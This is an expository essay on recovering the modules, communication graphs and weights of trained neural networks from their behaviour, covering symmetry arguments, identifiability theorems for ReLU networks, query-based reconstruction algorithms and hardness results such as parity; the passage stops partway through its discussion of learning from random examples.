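# Recovering the modules of a trained neural network and their connections: what behaviour reveals and what learnability theorems prove

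## Modules, communication graphs and what there is to recover

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each of a hundred labels. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the right ones. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write the network as $F_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and define its layers by $h_0(x) = x$ and $h_\ell(x) = \phi_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x))$. Each layer transforms the list of numbers it gets from the layer before. The network's *behaviour* is the map from $x$ to the final output, excluding anything inside the network.

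One way to divide a neural network is by layer. A more ambitious way is to look for parts that each do their own job and pass results to one another, roughly as the functions in a computer program do. Does a given trained network have such parts, and if so, how much could an observer work out about them?

Programmers can test, repair and reuse one component of a program without re-reading the rest. Lee and colleagues point out that little of this carries over to networks that engineers treat as monolithic functions. If a network did split into parts with narrow interfaces, engineers could check each part separately, then check the limited information that passes between them. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, add that engineers can update or troubleshoot one part at a time when different parts hold different knowledge. They also warn that modularity has no universally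 agreed definition. Here, a *module* is a part of a network that computes its own function and interacts with the rest only through its inputs and outputs.

### A room with a cat in it

That definition is close to the one in *Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning* (Ghazi, Panigrahy and Wang, 2019), whose running example is a network that processes a picture of a room. Each module detects one kind of thing. A low-level module finds edges, and a cat module finds cats using the edge module's outputs rather than the raw pixels. Ghazi and colleagues call each detection an *object* and the list of numbers the module outputs the object's *attribute vector*. For a cat, that vector might encode its size. They assume that the vector's entries are nonnegative and that it has length one, as in (0.6, 0.0, 0.8).

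One module can produce many objects. For example, a room contains many edges, and the network needs only one edge module to find them all.

The *communication graph* records which module outputs feed which modules while the network processes one input. In the room example, arrows run from edges to the cat, and from the cat and the other top-level objects to a special output module, which only groups them together. Each arrow has an importance weight, separate from the weights that training adjusts. The importance weights on an object's inputs are nonnegative and sum to one, so an edge might be 10% responsible for a cat. Ghazi and colleagues do not require a particular method for choosing these weights. With $k$ inputs, each can be set to $1/k$.

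The paper's setup starts from a network that somebody has already divided into modules, and it assumes access to the communication graph. According to a footnote, many models can be described as modular networks if they are separated appropriately, so describing a network this way is weak evidence that it has natural divisions.

### Fixed and input-dependent graphs

A *fixed graph* is a communication graph that is the same for every input. The simplest example is a chain of layers in which each layer always feeds the next. An *input-dependent graph* can differ from one input to the next. Sun and Guyon make much the same distinction between what they call static and conditional composition.

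When modules can fire more than once, the communication graph can change between inputs even if the wiring between modules is permanent. Suppose that the cat module always reads only from the edge module. A photograph with two cats still gives a different graph from a photograph with one, because the graph records outputs and the cat module now produces two. For Ghazi and colleagues, a fixed graph therefore means the same arrangement of objects every time, with only their attributes changing.

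The *routing rule* is the function that maps an input to the communication graph used on it. In a *mixture of experts*, the routing rule is a gating function that selects or weights a few subnetworks for each input. The gate is often a small trained network, but it need not be. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divide a layer into groups of neurons, measure how strongly each group responds to the input, keep the group with the strongest response and set the others to zero. Their routing rule compares magnitudes that the layer already computes.

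The example of an input-dependent graph that Ghazi and colleagues themselves give is the neural module network, which Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. It answers questions about images, and it builds a new network for each question out of a stock of reusable modules. Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" An off-the-shelf grammatical parser analyses the sentence, and a set of rules turns the parse into a layout:

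- One module scans the image and produces a heatmap of the red things. Another does the same for circles.
- A third module takes the circle heatmap and shifts it upwards, to cover the region above the circles.
- A fourth intersects the shifted heatmap with the red one.
- The last module inspects what is left and answers yes if it is not empty.

The shape of the parse determines all of this. Words at the leaves become heatmap modules, internal nodes become shifting or combining modules depending on how many inputs they have, and the root module depends on whether the question is a yes-or-no question. In their training set of questions about natural images, Andreas and colleagues counted 1,995 distinct modules and 66,549 distinct layouts, though no layout used more than four modules. In a synthetic set about coloured shapes, eight modules were enough to build 164 layouts.

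The parser is separate from the network of modules. It reads the question, and the modules work on the image. Knowing every module's weights would therefore not reveal the parser's routing rule. The rule also loses information, since "What is flying?" and "what are flying?" reduce to the same layout although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". To address this, Andreas and colleagues let a separate network read the question too and combined its predictions with those of the modules. An observer who sees only the final answer cannot see the two contributions separately. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), the parsing stage fixes the network's structure, and the system cannot recover from an error made there.

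(A warning about words. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) uses "fixed routing" for routing that a designer lays down in advance from expert knowledge, as against routing that the system learns. By that usage the hand-written rules of a neural module network count as fixed routing, and yet the graph changes with nearly every question. "Fixed" here always describes the graph.)

### Clusters of neurons and parts with a job

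Graph theory and much of neuroscience define a module differently, as a group of neurons with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. This definition covers only structure, so a group that meets it may or may not have a task of its own.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on a simple network with two groups of 25 neurons. Each group was densely connected inside, with a controllable fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the groups. Each group received its own image of a handwritten digit and had to recognise it. The correct response also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so in an idealised solution the groups need to share a single bit. For this network, $Q$, a standard measure of structural modularity, equals $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which reaches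 its maximum of 0.5 when the groups are disconnected.

By this measure, a network with $Q$ above 0.4 is very modular, with fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections. Even so, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation. They trained a probe to read each digit out of each group's activity, silenced a group and measured how much performance fell, and correlated the activity across inputs. All three measures rose sharply only when $Q$ came close to its ceiling. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is a toy network, but it is enough to show that a densely connected cluster need not perform a separate task.

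A network can also have functional modules that its structure does not show. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each time step) on eleven cognitive tasks and tested whether two of the tasks used separable parts of the network. They used a criterion from the study of brain injuries called double dissociation, which requires that damage to one part impair the first task and spare the second, and that damage to another part do the reverse. In networks with one common type of neuron, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.47 when the parts were allowed to be directions in the space of joint activity, so that every neuron could contribute to both.

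It is debatable how much we can conclude from that 0.47. Saha and colleagues knew the two tasks beforehand and used them to train the change of coordinates, so the method can only confirm a division of labour that somebody already suspects. A successful dissociation also does not show that the two parts exchange information only through a narrow interface, which the definition of a module requires.

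Rossigneux and Haroun remark that even a network built from separate modules can spread task-relevant information redundantly across them. Splitting a network after training can preserve a classifier's average accuracy while changing its answers near the decision boundary, where a small change flips the label. Lee and colleagues therefore compare a decomposed classifier with the original on inputs near that boundary, and they also require the components to be smaller than the original and different from one another. Language models mostly passed, but vision models often failed, which suggests that some networks may have no good modular description, at least of the kind that Lee and colleagues were looking for.

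### Three targets and four kinds of evidence

If a network has modules in the functional sense, there are three separate things to recover. The first is the function each module computes, such as how the cat module turns edge vectors into a cat vector. The second is the communication graph on a given input. The third is the routing rule, which would give the graph for inputs nobody has tried yet.

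Knowing the graphs used in training is not enough to recover the routing rule. A complete list of the 66,549 layouts from the training questions would not contain the layout for a new kind of question, which requires the parser and its rules. Ghazi and colleagues do not try to learn the routing rule. They make no assumptions about the process that produces the graphs, and they note that it could even be an uncomputable function. Their theorem concerns the modules and, when the graph is a fixed tree, the graph as well.

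What an observer can hope for depends on the evidence, which comes in four main kinds:

1. **Random input-output pairs.** Inputs arrive from some distribution, each with the network's output.
2. **Queries.** The observer chooses the input, and gets back the output.
3. **Pairs with a recorded trace.** Each pair comes with some record of what happened inside, such as the modules' outputs or a summary of them.
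4. **The weights.** The observer can read every parameter.

Queries are at least as good as random pairs, since one can always choose inputs at random. Weights are the strongest form of access, because anyone who has them can run the network on any input and record anything except a routing rule outside the network, as with the parser. Queries and traces have no clear ranking, because queries give control over the input while traces give a view inside the network.

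The 2019 theorem belongs with the results that use traces, because it recovers modules from input-output pairs that each come with a *sketch*, a compact summary of the computation. It does not recover them from behaviour alone. Ghazi and colleagues state plainly that, in general, nobody knew how to learn such a network from input-output pairs alone.

"Recover" also has two meanings. Something is *identifiable* if, given unlimited data and computing time, the evidence would determine it up to stated symmetries, which are harmless ambiguities such as which of two modules to call number one. Something is *learnable* if an observer can recover it to a stated accuracy from a feasible amount of data and computation. Something can be identifiable without being learnable, as a made-up network with two modules shows.

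Suppose a network with two modules takes a string of 60 bits and ten numbers as input. The first module outputs 1 if the bits match a secret string and 0 if they don't. The second outputs a weighted sum of the ten numbers, with weights that are not all zero. The network returns the product of the two outputs.

Behaviour identifies both modules, because a complete table of inputs and outputs would show the one string that can produce a nonzero output, and the rows with that string would give the weighted sum. But there are $2^{60}$ strings, about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$, so an observer who knows the design and tries a million strings a second would need roughly 18,000 years on average to find the right one. Until then, every output is zero and every choice of the ten weights fits the data equally well. The second module is therefore identifiable but, in practice, not learnable from queries.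 Always guessing zero predicts the network's output almost perfectly, so someone can imitate the whole network very accurately while knowing nothing about one of its modules.

A trace that records each module's output shows the weighted sum on every input, whether or not the input matches the secret string, so ten examples are normally enough to solve for the sum's ten weights. The trace doesn't reveal the string, because the first module's recorded output is 0 every time. Finding the string requires access to the network's weights, and in a plainly built network it can be read directly from them.

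## Why a network's behaviour does not fix its modules

Take the smallest modular network worth the name, a chain of two modules. One computes $f$, the next computes $g$, and the network returns $g(f(x))$. Now pick any invertible function $h$, which means any function that has an inverse $h^{-1}$ to undo it exactly. Replace $f$ by "$f$, then $h$", and replace $g$ by "$h^{-1}$, then $g$". The two changes cancel:

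$$(g \circ h^{-1})\big((h \circ f)(x)\big) = g(f(x)).$$

The rival network returns the same output as the original on every input, so input-output pairs cannot distinguish the two, regardless of how many are collected or how the inputs are chosen.

For example, let $f(u) = 2u$ and $g(u) = u + 3$, so that the chain computes $2u + 3$. Taking $h(v) = v + 2$ gives the rival modules $f'(u) = 2u + 2$ and $g'(u) = u + 1$, whose chain also computes $2u + 3$. On the input 5, the original passes 10 between its modules and the rival passes 12, but both return 13. More generally, for every number $c$, the modules $2u + c$ and $u + 3 - c$ chained in that order also compute $2u + 3$.

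Other choices of $h$ can change the modules more than a shift does. If $f$ is invertible, $h$ can be the inverse of $f$. The first module then returns its input unchanged and the second computes the whole function, as with $f'(u) = u$ and $g'(u) = 2u + 3$. An observer who wanted to reuse the doubling module elsewhere could not tell from the network's behaviour that it had one.

Sometimes $h$ is a harmless symmetry, such as a change from inches to centimetres in the sizes the cat module outputs. But if we treat every invertible $h$ as harmless, then a module that doubles its input and a module that leaves its input unchanged count as the same module, so recovering a module "up to symmetry" reveals very little about what it computes.

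### Copies and cuts

Behaviour does not determine the communication graph either. If a cat module and a chair module both read from one edge module, giving each its own copy of the edge module changes no outputs, but it adds a module to the graph and changes the arrows. The copies can also differ from each other, since each can have its own $h$.

Observers can also disagree about where one module stops and the next begins. A chain that doubles a number, adds 3 and squares the result can be split after the doubling or after the addition, and both splits give parts that meet the definition of a module. Two observers who choose different splits still agree on every step of the arithmetic, so reading the weights would not settle their disagreement.

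### What the activation function rules out

So far the modules could be any functions. An observer who knows the network's architecture (the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and how they combine their inputs) has much more information. In a standard layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed *activation function* $\sigma$ to the result. Inserting $h$ between two layers then requires absorbing $h$ into the weights on one side of $\sigma$ and $h^{-1}$ into the weights on the other. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) gives the usual reason why some transformations can be absorbed this way: they commute with $\sigma$, so applying them before or after it gives the same result.

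Reordering the neurons in a layer always works, because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. What else works depends on $\sigma$. The most common choice in the theory below is ReLU, which returns $\max(0, x)$. For any $a > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) writes this for a whole layer as

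$$\widetilde W^{(k)} = D W^{(k)}, \qquad \widetilde b^{(k)} = D b^{(k)}, \qquad \widetilde W^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{-1},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers.

The S-shaped function tanh does not allow this rescaling, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. But $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten tanh neurons thus has $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. These differ only in the order of the neurons and the sign of each one, so the differences seem harmless.

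Adding 2 is on neither list, so the trick with $2u + 3$ seems to be ruled out, but we can only be sure of that if the lists are complete.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) traces the question of whether behaviour determines weights back to Héctor Sussmann, who in 1992 gave conditions under which a minimal network with S-shaped activations, such as tanh, has unique weights. A network is *minimal* if no network with fewer neurons in its layers computes the same function. Some such condition is necessary because if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything, and if two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. In 1994 Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which the behaviour of a tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights, up to the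 standard symmetries. Under those conditions, an observer with unlimited data could in principle work out the whole wiring diagram of neurons from the network's behaviour.

### How a ReLU network shows its layers

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases. When the network has two inputs, each first-layer neuron creates a crease along the straight line where it switches on. A second-layer neuron also creates a crease where it switches on, but this crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease, because the neuron's inputs change slope there. So when two creases from different layers cross and only one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer.

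Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to recover weights up to permutation and scaling. The argument needs the creases of every two neurons in adjacent layers to cross, and it needs the creases to remain visible in the final output. Later theorems mostly concern which architectures can satisfy such conditions:

- Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) treated networks whose layers never get wider from the input onwards, with at least two neurons in each layer before the output. They proved that some region of weight space contains only settings that behaviour determines, provided that one compares them only with other *generic* settings. A generic setting is one without coincidences, such as three creases through one point, and almost all settings are generic.
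- Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, treated networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They proved that a set of weights with positive volume has no *hidden symmetries*, their term for changes beyond permutation and scaling that leave the function alone. Their result left out, for example, networks that first widen and then narrow to below the input's width.
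- Grillo and Montúfar require only that the input and every hidden layer have width two or more. For every such architecture they found an open set of weights that behaviour identifies among all settings of that architecture, including those with coincidences.

The last of these proofs fails if a hidden layer has only one neuron. Everything after that neuron depends on its single output, so the later creases run parallel and never cross as the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures of this kind have no identifiable weights.

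All three are existence theorems. In an open set, any sufficiently small change to a network's weights gives another network in the set, so the identifiable networks are not isolated cases, but the set could still be small. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and they list the size of the identifiable set among their open questions. The theorems also don't establish whether a particular trained network belongs to the set.

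### Where ReLU weights stay ambiguous

For one family of networks there is an exact test. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden layers, the first of them at least two neurons wide and no wider than the input. They proved that generic weights are identifiable unless the signs of the second hidden layer's incoming weights and biases fall into one of these patterns:

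1. Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this neuron never switches on, and its weights can vary freely.
2. Some neuron has only positive ones. It never switches off, so it makes no crease.
3. One first-layer neuron has positive weights to every neuron in the second hidden layer, and all the other weights and all the biases there are negative.

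In the last pattern, the second layer responds only where that one first-layer neuron is already on, and there ReLU is a straight line. Adding $t$ to the neuron's bias and subtracting $t$ times the connecting weight from each bias in the next layer therefore leaves the output unchanged, as long as $t$ is not too negative. This is the $2u + 3$ trick again. The activation function generally prevents such a shift, but not in a network where the bend in ReLU has no effect on the later layers' output.

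Gegenfurtner and colleagues' bounds on the identifiable share of weight space indicate how common these patterns are. For $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons in the two hidden layers, the share is at least $1 - n_2 2^{-n_1} - n_1 2^{-n_1 n_2}$ and at most $(1 - 2^{-(n_1+1)})^{n_2}$. With two neurons in each layer, it is between 37.5% and about 77%. With ten in each, it is between 99.0% and 99.5%. Ambiguity is therefore uncommon in shallow networks of reasonable width.

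Depth changes the picture. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and estimated the *functional dimension* of each, roughly the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. Grillo and Montúfar show that the ceiling is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, since rescaling uses up one direction per hidden neuron. A network below the ceiling has some further redundancy. Grigsby and colleagues found these shares of networks at the ceiling when the input and all hidden layers had the same width:

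| Width | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

With the input size fixed at five numbers, widening only the hidden layers slightly lowered the share. These networks were tiny and untrained, and reaching the ceiling is consistent with having no hidden symmetry but does not prove it. I would not extrapolate the percentages to a trained network with thousands of neurons per layer, but they show that an open set of identifiable weights can exist alongside a great many weights outside it.

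Some of the redundancy is in the connections between neurons. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, so the earlier one outputs zero whenever the later one is active, and the later one outputs zero on every input that activates the earlier one. Grigsby and colleagues point out that the weight between them can then usually change a little without changing the function, so an observer cannot determine the strength of that connection from the network's behaviour.

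Coincidences can hide the order of the layers as well. Grillo and Montúfar give the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\{0, \max\{x_2 - x_1 + 1,\, -x_2\}\},$$

which has three creases meeting at the point $(1, 0)$. They write down three networks that compute it. In each, a different one of the creases comes from the first layer and the other two from the second. All three networks have non-generic weights. For generic ones, the bends do show which neuron comes earlier wherever the relevant creases visibly cross.

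Checking a deep network two layers at a time does not, in general, establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three successive layers in which each adjacent pair is identifiable but the composition of all three is not.

Every result so far also assumes that the observer knows the output at every possible input, but real data cover only some inputs. If one corner pixel is black (zero) in every photograph, the weights on that pixel can take any value without affecting the network's fit to the photographs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which the first layer's weights can change in any way that contributes zero on all the observed inputs.

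### From neurons to modules

An observer who recovers every weight, up to permutation and scaling, has a list of neurons and the strengths of their connections. The theorems do not group those neurons into modules.

A neuron's position in the list doesn't show which module it belongs to, because permutation can mix the neurons of a cat module with those of a chair module. Even ten neurons can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Sometimes the weights suggest a grouping, for instance when two sets of neurons have no connections between them. Partial separation is weaker evidence, as the clusters of Béna and Goodman showed. No grouping of whole neurons is correct if the modules are directions in the joint activity of many neurons, as in the networks of Saha and colleagues.

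The double-add-square chain is a small example of the same problem. We can see all its weights, but where to divide it into modules is still a choice. This is one reason why rival explanations can remain even when all of a network's weights are known.

### Simplicity, sparsity and known interfaces

One could object that nobody would choose the stranger decompositions, since $2u$ followed by $u + 3$ is surely a better account of $2u + 3$ than $2u + 2$ followed by $u + 1$.

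Computing $2u + 3$ as $2u$ followed by $u + 3$ needs two constants, while some other decompositions need three. But $u + 1.5$ followed by $2u$ also needs only two, as does a single module that computes $2u + 3$. A preference for short descriptions therefore cuts an infinite family down to a handful but does not select one. Choosing among them requires a further preference, such as for whole numbers or for more modules rather than fewer, and the data do not supply it.

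In neural networks, the natural version of simplicity is minimality. Under Sussmann's other conditions, minimality is enough to make the weights of his networks identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar prove that it is not enough for ReLU networks. Their theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable.

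The construction puts two neurons in the last hidden layer that never switch off. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$ and their outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that together they contribute $v_1 a + v_2 b$. Now let the first neuron compute $a + 0.1b$ instead, and lower the second neuron's outgoing weight to $v_2 - 0.1v_1$. The contribution is

$$v_1(a + 0.1b) + (v_2 - 0.1v_1)b = v_1 a + v_2 b,$$

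exactly as before. In general one inserts an invertible matrix $M$ on one side of the pair and $M^{-1}$ on the other, keeping $M$ close enough to the identity that both neurons stay on. That is the invertible-map argument inside an ordinary ReLU network. No neuron is superfluous, but there is still a continuous family of answers to the question of what each of the two neurons computes.

A more basic worry about selecting the simplest network with a given behaviour is that training may not have produced it. If the trained network contains two copies of an edge detector, the network with the fewest neurons will contain only one. That smaller network is fine as a compact substitute, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what will break when a particular part of the trained network fails.

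Sparsity, the preference for few connections, adds a different assumption, which is that the true modules exchange little. Suppose one module outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and one later module uses only $a$ while another uses only $b$. An invertible map could replace the pair with $a + b$ and $a - b$, but both later modules would then need both numbers. That makes four connections instead of two, so sparsity rules out the mixture. It does not rule out replacing $a$ with $a^3$, which leaves the number of connections unchanged. Sparsity can therefore help to decide which quantities travel separately, but it does not fix the form in which they travel. It also gives misleading results whenever the true modules share a lot.

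A known interface is the strongest of these assumptions, but the knowledge can be partial, and the observer may know only the format of what passes between modules. Ghazi and colleagues, for example, assume that attribute vectors are nonnegative and have length one, which excludes rescaling. With two entries, such a vector is a point on a quarter of a circle. One can still move the points along the arc by any invertible rule and undo the move in the next module, without changing the network's behaviour.

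Knowing the values themselves does help. Suppose the observer of the $2u + 3$ chain knows that the first module computes some straight line $au + c$, and sees that it outputs 0 on the input 0 and 10 on the input 5. Then $a = 2$ and $c = 0$, which rules out the rivals, and the network's behaviour gives $g(v) = v + 3$ for the second module. But this requires looking inside the network, so it is no longer recovery from behaviour. In general, knowing these values also determines $g$ only on the values that $f$ produces. If $f$ never outputs a negative number, two candidates for $g$ that differ only on negative numbers will both fit everything the observer has seen, but they can give different outputs when $g$ is connected to a module that does produce negative numbers.

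## What queries can recover, and where learning becomes infeasible

An observer who can choose the inputs can look for the places where a ReLU network's output bends. The size of each bend depends on the weights of the neuron that switches there. This network, with one input and two neurons, is small enough to work through by hand:

$$N(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3-x).$$

Suppose the observer knows only that the network adds up the weighted outputs of some ReLU neurons. Two queries far to the left give the line $3 - x$, and two far to the right give $2x - 2$. These lines meet at $(5/3, 4/3)$. If the network had a single bend, $N(5/3)$ would be $4/3$, but the query returns $8/3$, so it has more than one. Another query nearby gives a third line, $x + 1$, which meets the first line at $x = 1$ and the second at $x = 3$. The slope therefore increases by 2 at $x = 1$, from $-1$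 to 1, and by 1 at $x = 3$, from 1 to 2.

A neuron's jump doesn't show which way it faces, because the slope rises by 2 both for $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where it goes from 0 to 2, and for $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where it goes from $-2$ to 0. The leftmost slope does show it here, because far to the left only left-facing neurons are on, and each contributes minus its jump. The slope there would be 0 if neither neuron faced left, $-2$ if only the neuron at 1 did, $-1$ if only the neuron at 3 did, and $-3$ if both did. The observer saw $-1$, so the neuron at 3 faces left and the neuron at 1 faces right.

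This worked because the two jumps differ. If both were 1, a leftmost slope of $-1$ would fit both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$. These functions differ only by the constant 2, so no query can tell them apart if the network may also add an unknown constant to its output.

Nor can any query tell $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$, which differ only by the harmless rescaling of the previous section.

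### One hidden layer

With $d$ inputs, the output is still linear on each piece between creases, and $d + 1$ queries within a piece determine it there. Along a straight line through input space, the network looks like the one-input example. At a bend on that line, the observer can work out the linear function on each side and subtract one from the other. The difference is the neuron's weights and bias, multiplied by its outgoing weight and possibly with the wrong sign.

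Those signs are a nuisance, since $k$ neurons can face in $2^k$ combinations of directions. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, note that earlier methods either limited the number of neurons or tried every combination. They avoid the problem by allowing the reconstruction an extra linear term. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + (3-x)$, so

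$$N(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + 3 - x$$

counts as an exact reconstruction. It agrees with the original on every input. But its second neuron is on exactly where the original's is off, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which inputs activate that neuron.

For $k$ neurons, Daniely and Granot's algorithm needs on the order of $kd + k\log(1/\delta)$ queries. The network has $k(d+2)$ weights and biases, so apart from the logarithmic term, this is a constant number of queries per parameter. $\delta$ measures how far the network is from coincidences such as two creases that nearly touch, or two pieces on which the output follows the same line. Almost every network has some positive $\delta$. They add that shifting each weight by a random amount of at most $2^{-d}$ almost always makes $\delta$ large enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time (bounded by a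 fixed power of the network's size).

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show what goes wrong without that assumption. Their example has three neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2a-w).$$

The output is zero except for a small triangular bump of width $w$ that starts at $a$. When two distant pieces follow different lines, an observer can find a bend between them by repeatedly halving the interval, and about 20 halvings locate it to one part in a million. Here the pieces on either side of the bump follow the same line, so the observer cannot tell which half to search. Finding a bump a millionth as wide as the interval takes roughly a million queries.

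*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for any finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each agree on all of them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't get around this. If the true network outputs zero everywhere, every answer is zero, and another network with a bump between the queries would give the same answers. Exact recovery from finitely many queries therefore always needs some assumption about the weights. For analytic activation functions such as tanh, which are smooth enough to equal their own power series, finitely many queries can be enough.

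Chen and colleagues make no such assumption and aim only to approximate the network. Their algorithm works for any network with one hidden layer and returns a network whose average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ when the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and $1/\varepsilon$. A very narrow bump hardly affects the average error, so the algorithm can miss it and still meet the error bound. The algorithm also replaces clusters of nearly identical neurons with a few representatives, then fits the outgoing weights by linear regression. The resulting network can predict very accurately with a different number of neurons from the original, so, as Daniely and Granot point out, an approximate reconstruction does not reveal even the original network's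 width.

### Two or more hidden layers

When a network has a second hidden layer, a line through input space crosses creases from both layers, so the observer also has to work out which layer each crease belongs to. Daniely and Granot's second algorithm does this and recovers the whole network, again up to linear terms, with polynomially many queries. It requires a positive $\delta$ and a first hidden layer no wider than the input. A small change in any first-layer neuron's output must also always change the final output, which is true for most weights if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Daniely and Granot knew of no earlier polynomial-time result for networks this deep.

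For networks of any depth, Rolnick and Kording's method in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* works through the layers in order. The equations of the straight creases give the first layer's weights. To get a weight in a later layer, the observer measures how sharply a crease bends. Take a second-layer neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - 1\big).$$

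The second-layer neuron's crease is the set of points where $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y) = 1$. To the left of $x = 0$, this is the horizontal line $y = 1$. At $x = 0$, the first-layer neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ switches on, and the crease bends onto the line $y = 1 - 3x$. The slope changes from 0 to $-3$, which shows that the weight from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is three times the weight from $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$.

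The proof needs the creases of connected neurons to cross, because without a crossing there is no bend to measure. For the first layer, Rolnick and Kording expect the number of queries to grow as the input size times the total number of neurons times the logarithm of the first layer's width. For later layers, the number depends on how the creases are arranged. It can be as low as a constant per parameter, but they give no general polynomial bound.

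They tested the method on small fully connected networks, both untrained and trained. Some were trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, others to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points with ten coordinates each. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers. When they varied that layer's width and kept the others at ten neurons, the number of queries grew in proportion to the width. In two-layer networks they also recovered most of the second layer, though the method sometimes missed a small fraction of its weights, as the theory predicts for creases that don't cross. The recovered weights and biases were very close to the true ones.

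These results for trained networks are encouraging, though modest in scale. Rolnick and Kording acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats the method. It also doesn't apply to networks with pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values and are common in image recognition, because pooling creates its own creases. Grillo and Montúfar's identifiability theorem covers many more architectures than the query algorithms do, but it provides neither a query count nor a recovery method.

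### Enough data, but no way to use it

*Finite Probes Suffice* also has a positive result for ReLU networks. Suppose an observer draws enough inputs at random and finds a network of the right shape that agrees with the target on all of them. With high probability, that network is close to the target on average over the input distribution.

This theorem does not provide a method for finding such a network. The search can take impractically long, and there is strong evidence that every method would take that long for some families of networks, which would make them identifiable but not learnable in practice.

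The standard setting is *learning from random examples*. Given random input-output pairs without noise, the learner has to return a function with a small average squared error. The function can take any form that a computer can evaluate quickly, so it need not be a neural network, let alone one with the same modules as the original. A learner is efficient if it runs in polynomial time.

If no efficient learner can predict a network's output, no efficient observer can recover its modules and connections, because anyone who had them could run them and predict the output. But recovery can be infeasible even when prediction is feasible, as in the earlier example of the network with the secret 60-bit string.

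### Parity

The simplest hard example uses a *parity function*. The input is a list of bits, and a secret subset of the positions matters. The output is 1 if an odd number of the secret bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If there are three secret bits and $s$ is their sum, then three neurons compute the parity:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2).$$

For $s = 0, 1, 2, 3$ this gives 0, 1, 0, 1. A subset of $k$ bits needs $k$ neurons, so these networks are small, but 100 input bits have $2^{100}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{30}$.

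An observer can find the subset with 100 queries, because setting one bit to 1 and the rest to 0 shows whether that bit is in the subset. Random examples are nearly as good. Each gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the subset, and slightly more than 100 examples are normally enough to solve the equations by Gaussian elimination.

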